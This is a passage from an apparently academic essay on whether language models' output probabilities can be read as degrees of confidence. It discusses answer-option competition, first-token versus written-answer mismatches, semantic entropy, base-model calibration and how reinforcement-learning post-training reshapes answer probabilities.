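where $\hat{y}$ is the most probable option and $y_2$ the runner-up. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the puddle would reach only 0.45 and still lose. If the two options had 0.40 and 0.30, the unlisted 0.30 would be larger than the gap of 0.10, and competition might have decided the result.

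The test establishes how the options rank, but not their exact probabilities. In the first case, the bath certainly ranks first, but its probability across all its wordings could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. The ranking is enough for marking an exam, but using the probability as a degree of confidence requires the figure itself.

Competition was easy to reduce. When the prompt listed the options with letters and included one worked example, all six models put nearly all their probability on those letters. For models fine-tuned to follow instructions, two examples ensured that competition could have affected at most 5% of the questions in any of three datasets.

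If competition were the main limit on the models' accuracy, their accuracy should have risen as well. It did for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, both instruction-tuned. It stayed about the same for two other models, one base and one instruction-tuned. Two base models, curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompts that led them to put the least probability on the listed options. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that those prompts, which contained only the question, were closest to the ordinary text the models were trained on.

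They also separated the effect of showing the options from that of showing the question. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, showing the models the options without the question raised the total probability on those options from 0% to 67% on average. Accuracy, which is 25% for pure guessing, changed by only about 6 points. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points on average but raised the total probability on the options by only 3 points. That total therefore mostly reflected whether the model had recognized the answer format, while how the model divided it among the options depended more on the question. A probability of 30% on one option is hard to interpret unless we know how much of the other 70% is on rival answers and how much is on text that doesn't answer the question.

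*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) suggests that the wording of answer options can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, as well as less. When the options in an easy science test were reworded, some of a small model's answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, in roughly equal numbers in Spanish. One correct Spanish option about genetic inheritance, "transmitidos por dos progenitores" ("transmitted by two parents"), had a log-probability of −19.2. The shorter "De ambos progenitores" ("from both parents"), which gives the same answer, had −11.7. If these are natural logarithms, the shorter wording was about 1,800 times as probable.

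### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Lettered options make scoring easy, because the tester only has to compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. This method ignores every other token. Suppose the first token has a 95% chance of being "Sure", a 2% chance of being "C" and a 1% chance of being "A". The tester records "C", but the reply will most likely begin with "Sure" and may then give A as the answer.

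Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two ways of scoring in six instruction-tuned models. They let each model write a reply, used a trained classifier to identify the option the reply chose, and checked whether it matched the most probable letter at the first token. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the mismatch was as high as 66.2% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 13.3% for the 70-billion version. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, later added a Gemma model, which had the largest mismatch of all on MMLU:

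| Model | Mismatch on MMLU | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Gemma's first-token probabilities picked the right answer only slightly more often than guessing would, though its written answers were right half the time. This was partly because Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", which pushed the answer letter back to the third token. Reading the probabilities at the third token made the scores somewhat more stable, but still less stable than those from the written answers.

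Refusals caused many of the mismatches on survey questions. Llama 2 7B refused to answer about half of these questions, and a refusal has no answer letter to match. It also refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so the first-token method recorded answers that no user would have received. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not remove it.

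Giving the models a sample answer often made the problem worse. When the template included "Answer: C" as an example of the format, Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time by the first-token method, compared with 32% when it was told to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. The extra probability on "C" came from the formatting example, so it did not reflect confidence that C was the right answer to the survey question.

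The written answers were also more stable where the mismatch was large. *Look at the Text* shuffled the order of the options and measured how much the chosen content varied, with 0 meaning no variation. For Gemma, the score was 0.87 using the first token and 0.56 using the written answer. For a Mistral model with a mismatch of about 10%, both scores were 0.52. This makes sense, since the first token can stand in for the written answer when a model reliably begins with its choice.

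These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer assistants may follow format instructions better, but later papers still treat the problem as current. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) adds a case in which the first token is a valid option letter but not the model's answer. A reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" starts with the token "A", which is just an article there. The paper's remedy is prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply so that the next token should be the answer.

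Prefilling does not always concentrate probability on valid answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked instruction-tuned models to choose a number and measured the probability that the reply was a valid number and nothing else. For a range of 30 numbers, this probability was between 0.211 and nearly 1 in the conditions the study retained, but fell as low as 0.002 in others. For one Mistral model, it stayed below 0.0001 in every range despite prefilling. Even if such a model gave "7" most of the probability among the numbers, that would describe replies it almost never writes. The study also had to multiply each number's probability by the probability that the reply stopped there, because "1" also begins "14" and "17".

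Scoring by probability and scoring by sampled text would sometimes disagree even if the answer were always in the expected place. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which analyses tests of whether models misgender people, derives a minimum rate of disagreement that depends on how dominant the most probable token is. If "she" has a probability of 70% and the sampler draws at random according to the probabilities, the text will contain a different word 30% of the time. Random sampling can't explain the main results for Llama 2 and Gemma, because both 2024 papers always took the most probable token when generating text.

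### Forcing a different opening

In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) tested whether an improbable opening leads to a worse answer. They used mathematics problems, where replies typically open with a word such as "First", "Let" or "To" and then work through the problem. For each problem, they ranked the possible first tokens by probability, forced the model to begin with a token of a given rank, let it write the rest normally, and checked the final answer.

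The results below are for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The two middle columns show the average probabilities of the top-ranked and twentieth-ranked openers, and the last column shows how accuracy changed from the top-ranked opener to the twentieth.

| Model | Top opener | 20th opener | Accuracy, top to 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.653 | 0.000013 | 87.7% to 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.773 | 0.00000005 | 92.5% to 90.3% |
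| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 0.000004 | 96.4% to 90.1% |
| Gemma4-31B-it | 0.995 | 0.0000003 | 96.66% to 96.63% |

The post-trained Gemma 4 model gave its twentieth opener a probability of about 3 in 10 million, yet did essentially as well when forced to use it. A reader who took that probability as the model's confidence in the opener would badly underestimate how well the solution would turn out.

With a forced start, accuracy fell by at most 6.3 points across nine model-dataset pairs, and Kim and No describe it as nearly flat. That is fair when the probabilities differ by factors of a thousand to ten million, but the drop can still matter. Qwen3.6-27B had the largest drop, and its error rate nearly tripled, from 3.6% to 9.9%.

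The base version of Gemma 4 spread its probabilities more widely over the openers than the post-trained version did, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% with the top opener to 55.3% with the twentieth. An opener's probability therefore did carry some information about what would follow. This may be because a base model continues text of all kinds, and in ordinary text a careful solution is less likely after an odd opening. The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training removed the connection, or why post-training made the distribution so much sharper.

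The first token had little effect on accuracy, but it did affect the rest of the text. Kim and No removed the first token from each solution and measured how much the rest differed in meaning. Solutions that all began with the twentieth-ranked token varied more than normally sampled ones, and solutions with first tokens drawn evenly from the top twenty varied most.

The finding depends on the reply still being able to reach the right answer after a different first token. A solution that starts with "Initially" instead of "To" can do so because the model hasn't done any of the arithmetic yet. But if the first token is already the answer, as when an assistant replies to the Australia question with only a city name, forcing "Sydney" makes the reply wrong.

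### Grouping replies by meaning

Sampling full replies avoids the need to list options or guess where the answer will appear. Kuhn and colleagues sort the sampled replies by meaning and measure how widely they are spread, using a quantity they call semantic entropy:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

The entropy is summed over meanings instead of strings, so it is 0 when every reply means the same thing and grows as the replies spread over more meanings. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. In another, "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" and has the same probability, 0.4. The entropy over strings is 0.94 in both examples. The entropy over meanings is also 0.94 in the first, but it is 0.33 in the second because the two wordings of Paris count as one meaning with a probability of 0.9.

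Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method further. They sample ten replies to the same question. A second model then compares replies and judges whether one entails the other, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be true. Two replies go into the same group only if each entails the other. The second model also sees the question, because "Paris" is not a claim on its own, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Finally, they compute the entropy over the groups.

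Suppose ten samples for the Australia question come out like this:

| Reply | Count | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 3 | Canberra |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 2 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra." | 1 | Canberra |
| "Australia's capital is Canberra." | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney." | 2 | Sydney |
| "The capital is Sydney." | 1 | Sydney |

Treating the six strings as six different answers gives an entropy of 1.70. The two groups, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, give a semantic entropy of 0.61. The larger group's share, 0.7, is the model's semantic confidence. Only a test against outcomes can show whether such shares match how often the answers are right.

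This version of the calculation only counts replies, so it also works for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The other version weights each group by the probabilities of its replies and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It averages the probabilities per token so that long replies don't count for less, which means the weights are not exactly the sums in the formula for $P(c \mid x)$. The two versions performed about equally well.

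Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. So variation in wording had obscured useful information about accuracy. This supports a limited form of the credence inference, one based on many complete replies, with little or no reliance on the probability of a single token.

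Longer texts need an extra step because two samples can differ in topic, which doesn't indicate doubt. For example, if a model writes a biography twice, the second sentence might be about family the first time and work the next. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim could answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions and grouped the answers by meaning.

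### Who decides that two answers mean the same

The result depends on the judge. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it 92.7% accurate on one question set and 95.5% on another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several automatic methods with groupings made by people and found agreement over pairs of replies of between 0.79 and 0.89. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) turns each reply into a list of numbers and groups replies whose lists are close together, without an entailment judge. Its rules for separating groups therefore determine what counts as the same answer.

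Whether two answers count as the same depends on what the user wants to know, so better judges would not settle every case. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies give 1998 and others give 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method puts them in different groups and wrongly flags the answer as unreliable. Separating them would be correct for a user who needs the exact date.

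Paraphrases are often similar in meaning without being identical, and *Apples to Apples?* (2026) concludes that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give two paraphrases similar probabilities. Grouping them therefore means choosing to ignore certain differences, which is reasonable when those differences don't matter to the question.

Small samples cause a different error. A meaning with 5% probability is missing from ten samples about 60% of the time, and the calculation then gives it a probability of zero. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that the usual approximations underestimate semantic entropy for this kind of question-answering, and that estimating the total number of possible meanings, including unseen ones, corrects the bias.

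If a model outputs "Sydney" in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is 0 even though the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch answers that change arbitrarily between samples, and they say it can't catch errors a model makes consistently. If Wagner and Abend are right that training for accuracy favours repeating the best guess, such training would tend to lower semantic entropy on questions where the guess is weak.

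Hedged replies are harder to group by meaning. Suppose five replies to the France question say "Paris" and five say "probably Paris". Strict mutual entailment puts these in separate groups, because "probably Paris" allows for another city. The semantic entropy is then 0.69, the same as for five replies of "Paris" and five of "Lyon", although all ten replies name the same city. Merging the two groups lowers the entropy to 0, but ten replies of "probably Paris" would then get the same score as ten of "Paris", so the score would not reflect the hedging. Grouping by city and recording the hedges separately keeps both kinds of information, but someone still has to decide which phrases count as hedges and how much doubt each one expresses.

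## When a base model's sampled answers are calibrated

When seven of ten sampled replies name Canberra, the 0.7 share works as a degree of confidence only if answers with that much agreement are right about 70% of the time. Base models often meet this standard, even though their only training is in predicting text. This calibration is the best evidence for reading the shares as credences, and researchers have partly proved an explanation for it.

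### Lettered options

The early evidence came from multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on in the prompt, then read off the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on many sets of questions, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included five worked examples.

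The results depended heavily on the question format. Kadavath and colleagues thought it crucial for the model to see the options first, because otherwise wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't fix this. With ordinary options, a model only has to compare them, but to assess "none of the above" it has to judge whether each option is right on its own, which is closer to having a credence in a proposition. When the questions instead asked whether one proposed answer was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

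Kadavath and colleagues also inferred something like self-knowledge from calibration. In their view, a model that gives calibrated answers when asked whether it knows something "must know something about what it knows".

### Confidence in a meaning

A letter is a single token, so those results don't show whether free-text answers are calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested this with a function $B$ that takes a question and a reply and returns a class. Here $B$ groups replies by meaning, and the probability of a class is again the total probability of the replies in it.

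For question $x$, the semantic confidence is $\pi_x(k^*)$, the probability of the largest class, $k^*$. Nakkiran and colleagues estimated it from 50 replies per question, sampled at temperature 1. For trivia questions, a second language model reduced full-sentence replies to short answers and judged which ones agreed, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" counted as the same answer. For most of the maths questions, simple text matching was enough.

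If 35 of the 50 replies name Canberra, the semantic confidence is 0.7, and the question counts as answered correctly because Canberra is the reference answer. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $v$,

$$P\big(B_x(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = v\big) = v$$

where $y$ is the reference answer and $B_x(y)$ is its class. So among all the questions on which 70% of the replies agree, the most common answer must be right 70% of the time. Accuracy here belongs to the most common answer, which can be right much more often than a single reply.

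### Why miscalibration would leave an easy gain

Minimizing cross-entropy loss doesn't guarantee calibration. The loss is lowest for a perfect forecast, which is calibrated, but no real network is perfect. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that even logistic regression, a simple and widely used method, can be badly miscalibrated. It also shows that a condition weaker than perfect forecasting is enough. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody can lower its loss by relabelling its forecasts, for example by changing every 70% to 60%.

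Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on 1,000 questions, but its most common answer is right on only 600 of them. Ignoring differences in wording, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

Changing 70% to 60% lowers the loss to 0.673. This requires knowing only that 70% has been too high, and nothing new about any of the questions. If the answers had been right 70% of the time, changing 70% to any other number would have raised the loss.

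A language model doesn't output its semantic confidence, so the relabelling has to act on strings. Nakkiran and colleagues multiply the probability of every string in the largest class by the same factor, $e^{\tau}$, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The number $\tau$ may depend on the semantic confidence and lies between −1 and 1. To turn 70% into 60%, the factor is 0.643 and $\tau$ is about −0.44. If $p$ is the original model and $p_\tau$ the adjusted one, their theorem is that perfect calibration over the classes is equivalent to

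$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(y \mid x)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_\tau(y \mid x)\big] \quad \text{for every rule } \tau$$

A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its average loss. For the questions at any one confidence level, moving $\tau$ slightly away from 0 changes the loss at a rate equal to confidence minus accuracy. If the two differ, a small shift in one direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is 0, and because the loss curve is convex, no larger shift helps either. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss.

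The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping strings, so it doesn't show that real base models are calibrated. To conclude that they are, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training finds every reduction in loss that the network could easily learn. An earlier proof supports this only partially, by showing that training a slightly larger network removes the gains that a small one can represent. But the assumption is plausible for language models, because their developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often kept training to improve accuracy after the loss on held-out images had begun to rise, which may explain why some of those classifiers were badly overconfident.

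### What the network must predict about its own reply

Even a simple adjustment to whole replies might be hard to learn, because the network controls only one token at a time. To make replies that name Canberra less likely, it has to change the first token's probabilities according to how replies with each opening usually end. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the adjustment multiplies each candidate token's probability by

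$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

before rescaling, where $g$ is the probability that a reply continuing with that token will end up in the largest class. Here is an invented example in which 70% of replies name Canberra and the adjustment lowers this to 60%.

| First token | Probability | Share that name Canberra ($g$) | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.643 | 0.24 |
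| "The" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.60 |
| "Sydney" | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.16 |

The probability of "The" stays the same because replies that start with it name Canberra as often as replies overall. The correction to those replies comes later, at the city's name.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a network that already has $g$ needs only a small extra computation to apply the factor. They don't prove that training would produce this computation, so this step is also partly conjecture. The argument also requires the network to have some estimate of which answers it is likely to give before it produces the first token, though the estimate doesn't have to identify the correct answer.

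Their main prediction is therefore that a base model should be calibrated on questions similar to its training data if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The prediction doesn't cover models trained with other objectives, or questions whose answers emerge only through written reasoning.

### Testing the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths questions, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models. The researchers prompted the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, on the maths questions only, written reasoning followed by an answer. Each prompt included five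 worked examples in the requested style.

| Model and answer style | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, written reasoning | No | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, short answer or sentence | No | Many overconfident |
| Post-trained, written reasoning | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

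The same answer can be worded as many different sentences, yet base models were about as well calibrated when they answered in full sentences as when they gave short answers. Model size also made little difference. Even base models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate ones were no better calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on the questions it usually gets wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of multiple-choice letters.

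The results for post-trained models fit the theory but are a weaker test of it, since the theory allows such models to be calibrated or miscalibrated. The most informative comparison used three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy loss, and a version of that fine-tuned model further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones and doesn't use cross-entropy loss. With full-sentence answers, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

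The theory would lead us to expect this, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and the DPO version was also trained on different data. In the 2025 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. That wording covers DPO more clearly, but it also seems to include fine-tuning on examples, which did less harm in the Mistral comparison.

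### Why written reasoning makes base models underconfident

Base models were calibrated on maths questions when they answered immediately, so the subject didn't cause the miscalibration. Suppose a model writes 50 solutions to one problem, of which 30 reach the right answer and 20 contain slips that lead to different wrong answers. The most common answer is right, and its semantic confidence is 60%. If many problems turn out like this, the model is underconfident, because the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right nearly every time.

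In this example, a user who samples only one solution still has a 60% chance of getting the right answer. The underconfidence applies only to the result of the vote, so it would be wrong to tell that user to trust that solution more than 60%.

Shifting probability toward the most common answer would lower the loss, but to do this the network would need to predict, while writing the first line, which answer most of its solutions will reach. On a hard problem, it can't predict this until it has written most of the working. Written reasoning is useful because it leads to answers the network couldn't have produced at once, and the argument for calibration no longer applies for the same reason.

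### Can the model predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the self-prediction condition more directly by training LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a network whose original parameters stay fixed. Each adapter learned to give, immediately after the question, the final answer that the original model would have produced in its usual style. They trained the adapters on 50 sampled answers per question, right or wrong, and tested them on 2,000 held-out GSM8K questions. The score was the adapter's loss minus the lowest possible loss, which is the semantic entropy of the original model's answers. A score of 0 means the adapter reproduced the distribution of answers exactly.

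They did this for five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model in all three answer styles, which gave 15 cases. Where the gap was small, the original model was well calibrated. The gap and the calibration error were both large when the models wrote out their reasoning, and when the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered in full sentences. That small model is useful evidence because base models are generally calibrated when they answer in sentences, and the adapter test detected this exception.

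Still, the test covers only one model family and one set of questions. In all the other bad cases, the answers include written reasoning, so most of the correlation could come from some other feature of those answers.

### How far this supports the credence inference

Semantic confidence largely avoids Keeling and Street's worry about tokens and propositions, because it attaches to an answer however it is worded. It also tracks accuracy across very different kinds of question, even though the model was not trained on whether its answers were right. If the proposed explanation is correct, the network has information about the spread of its answers before it starts answering. A defender of the credence inference could reasonably say that this is much of what we would expect if the model had degrees of confidence.

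A forecast of text can be calibrated against facts if, as the theory assumes, the reference answers come from the same distribution as the text the model learned to predict. Text in general doesn't have to be true. A quiz with five correctly answered examples probably makes the rest of the text look like an answer key, where the usual continuation is nearly always the true answer. Wagner and Abend described this favourable case, in which writers know the facts and report them faithfully.

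When many writers share a misconception, an answer can be common in text and still be wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect that base models might be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, although they didn't test this. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA, but their prompts listed the answer options.

Other results also depend on the test. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the average probability of an answer's tokens as the confidence score and found that base models were better calibrated than their post-trained versions on TriviaQA. *SupportCal* (2026) reports the same general pattern. But when *BaseCal* had three base models score answers written by their post-trained versions, the ECE was 0.03 to 0.11 on TriviaQA and 0.16 to 0.32 on three other sets of factual questions. The Apple results used different answers and a different measure of confidence,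 so these findings don't contradict them. A claim that base models are calibrated therefore needs to specify the prompt, the questions and the measure.

Lamb and colleagues (2025) found in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* that adjusting the sampling temperature can improve semantic calibration.

Even with all of this fixed, the confidence figure may be badly wrong for a recognizable part of the question set. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answer to each of 100 questions, 50 about capitals and 50 about dates. If it gets 45 of the capitals and 25 of the dates right, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, although its confidence should be 90% on capitals and 50% on dates. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models should be calibrated on each group separately if they can easily tell the groups apart, as they could here. This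 argument doesn't cover differences that are hard to detect from the question.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested only the most common answer, so their result covers a semantic confidence of 30% only when it belongs to that answer, which excludes the 30% on "Sydney". If 70% of replies give one answer and 30% give another, calibration implies that the first is right 70% of the time. The second could be right anywhere from 0% to 30% of the time, because the truth may be a third answer that the model never gave. They don't expect calibration to hold for every answer at once when there are many possible answers, because the network would have too many adjustments to learn.

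### Calibrated without knowing much

A forecaster can also be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Suppose a test has 1,000 statements, of which 600 are true. Half are about geography, with 400 true, and half are about history, with 200 true. Three programs give each statement a probability of being true:

| Program | Probability of "true" | Accuracy of its best guess | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
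| Ignores the statement | 60% every time | 60% | 0.67 |
| Checks only the subject | 80% for geography, 40% for history | 70% | 0.59 |
| Has the answer key | 100% or 0% | 100% | 0 |

All three programs are perfectly calibrated. Replacing the first program's 60% with another number would not lower its loss, but reading the statements would. Its 60% describes the test as a whole, so it would be strange to say that the program is 60% confident that the Nile is in Africa.

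A base model that is calibrated on trivia can't be much like the first program. No single answer is right for more than a tiny share of trivia questions, so a program that ignored the question would be calibrated only if its confidence were near 0. If a base model's most common answers have a confidence of 80% and are right 80% of the time, the network must have information about those questions.

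The second program is a more serious comparison, because a network might mainly have learned which kinds of question are hard. Kadavath and colleagues examined a related possibility using two models of about equal ability but different pretraining data. They trained the models to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, and each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. So the predictions probably used some information about the particular model as well as the general difficulty of the questions.

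Calibration still doesn't show that the model has a credence in each answer. A network could simply reproduce the right answer frequencies for each detailed kind of question, and its calibration results would match those of a network with a 70% credence in every case. Sampled answers also differ from how a person with that credence would answer. Someone who is 70% confident that Australia's capital is Canberra says "Canberra", perhaps with a hedge, rather than answering "Sydney" three times in ten. Their doubt affects whether they would bet on the answer or look it up. To find out whether a model's 70% plays a similar role, researchers would have to test whether it affects anything besides how often the model gives each answer.

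## How post-training changes the probabilities

Post-training changes the scoring that made base models calibrated. Pretraining penalizes poor forecasts of the next token, but in reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes an answer and a scoring system gives that answer a reward. A model asked for Australia's capital gets the same reward for answering "Canberra" whether it had given that answer a probability of 60% or 99%.

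### How a reward tilts the distribution

Reward alone would eventually push all the probability onto the highest-scoring answer. The penalty for moving away from the earlier model limits this. It also helps to keep the language fluent and to stop training from exploiting flaws in the scoring. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give the usual objective, which amounts to maximizing

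$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the earlier model's probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the new probability, and $r(y)$ is the reward. The first sum is the average reward. The other sum, called the KL divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. This penalty is the only part of the objective that favours keeping probability on more than one answer. The best possible distribution is

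$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the total of the numerators over all answers. To see why, we can rewrite the objective as

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The sum is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is 0 only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $J$ is highest there.

Suppose the earlier model gives Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.10, and "Canberra" earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the formula multiplies Canberra's 0.60 by $e^2$, or 7.39, to give 4.43, and leaves the other two alone. Dividing by the total of 4.83 gives 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. Other values of $\beta$ give very different results:

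| $\beta$ | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.99997 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

Sydney's probability can fall from 30% to 6% without any new evidence about Australia. The result would be the same whether the reward of 1 for "Canberra" came from a grader who checked an atlas or a rater who just liked short words ending in "a". How far Sydney falls depends on $\beta$, which the developer chooses. Answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio, so Sydney is still three times as probable as Melbourne in every row.

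Rewarding only correct answers doesn't prevent the problem. Suppose the network can't tell apart a large group of questions. On each one, it gives 60% to its first choice, 30% to its second and 10% to its third, and these are right at those same rates, so it is perfectly calibrated. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.6 for the first choice, 0.3 for the second and 0.1 for the third. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula raises the first choice to 97%, though it is still right only 60% of the time. Wagner and Abend would object to calling this overconfidence, but a user can no longer take the probability as a measure of how often such answers are right.

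### A reward for tone alone

Now suppose raters reward any reply that states its answer flatly, whether or not it's right. Flat replies earn 1, hedged replies earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5 again.

| City | Flat replies before | Hedged replies before | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

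Flat replies rise from 60% to 92% of the total. Sydney gains 9 points because the earlier model usually named it without a hedge, as a writer who has never doubted a misconception might. If all three cities had started with the same mix of flat and hedged replies, their totals would have stayed the same and only the hedges would have become rarer. So a reward for style can change the answers' probabilities a lot or not at all, depending on which answers came in that style.

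### Rewards that carry no information

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training can miss it. Random rewards have the same average for every answer, so the formula predicts no change. Clay and colleagues tested this on a version of OLMo 3, a family of open models, that had already been fine-tuned on example answers. They trained it with random rewards between 0 and 1, using only 100 maths prompts. The entropy of its output fell slightly, meaning its probabilities became more concentrated. Its accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 training steps, though its MMLU score dropped by only about three points.

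They explain that the model samples its more probable answers more often, so those answers receive more of the random rewards, and repeated training on a few prompts strengthens them. With 10,000 varied prompts, entropy rose instead, and scores collapsed on all the tests. The maths result shows that a model can become more certain while getting much worse, even when the reward gives it nothing to learn from.

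Training can also leave a rare answer well short of the probability given by the formula. In another of their experiments, a model earned a reward only for writing one particular film quotation. The quotation's probability rose from 3.52% to 99.9% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 0.48% to 10% in Qwen3-1.7B. If the same value of $\beta$ applied to both, the formula would give about 99% for the smaller model. But a model has to write the quotation before it can earn the reward, and Qwen3-1.7B rarely wrote it. An answer's final probability therefore depends partly on which answers the model happened to sample during training.

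### Base models against their assistants

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested an assistant made from their own base models by RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences determine the rewards. Its probabilities appeared very miscalibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) became the standard reference for this effect. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) cite its account of how RLHF affected GPT-4's calibration as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. OpenAI also found that the base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the miscalibration.

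Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) make the most detailed recent comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They examine how much of the damage comes from post-training itself and how much from the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's messages from an assistant's. Earlier tests had nearly always used the template for the post-trained model and plain text for the base model, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

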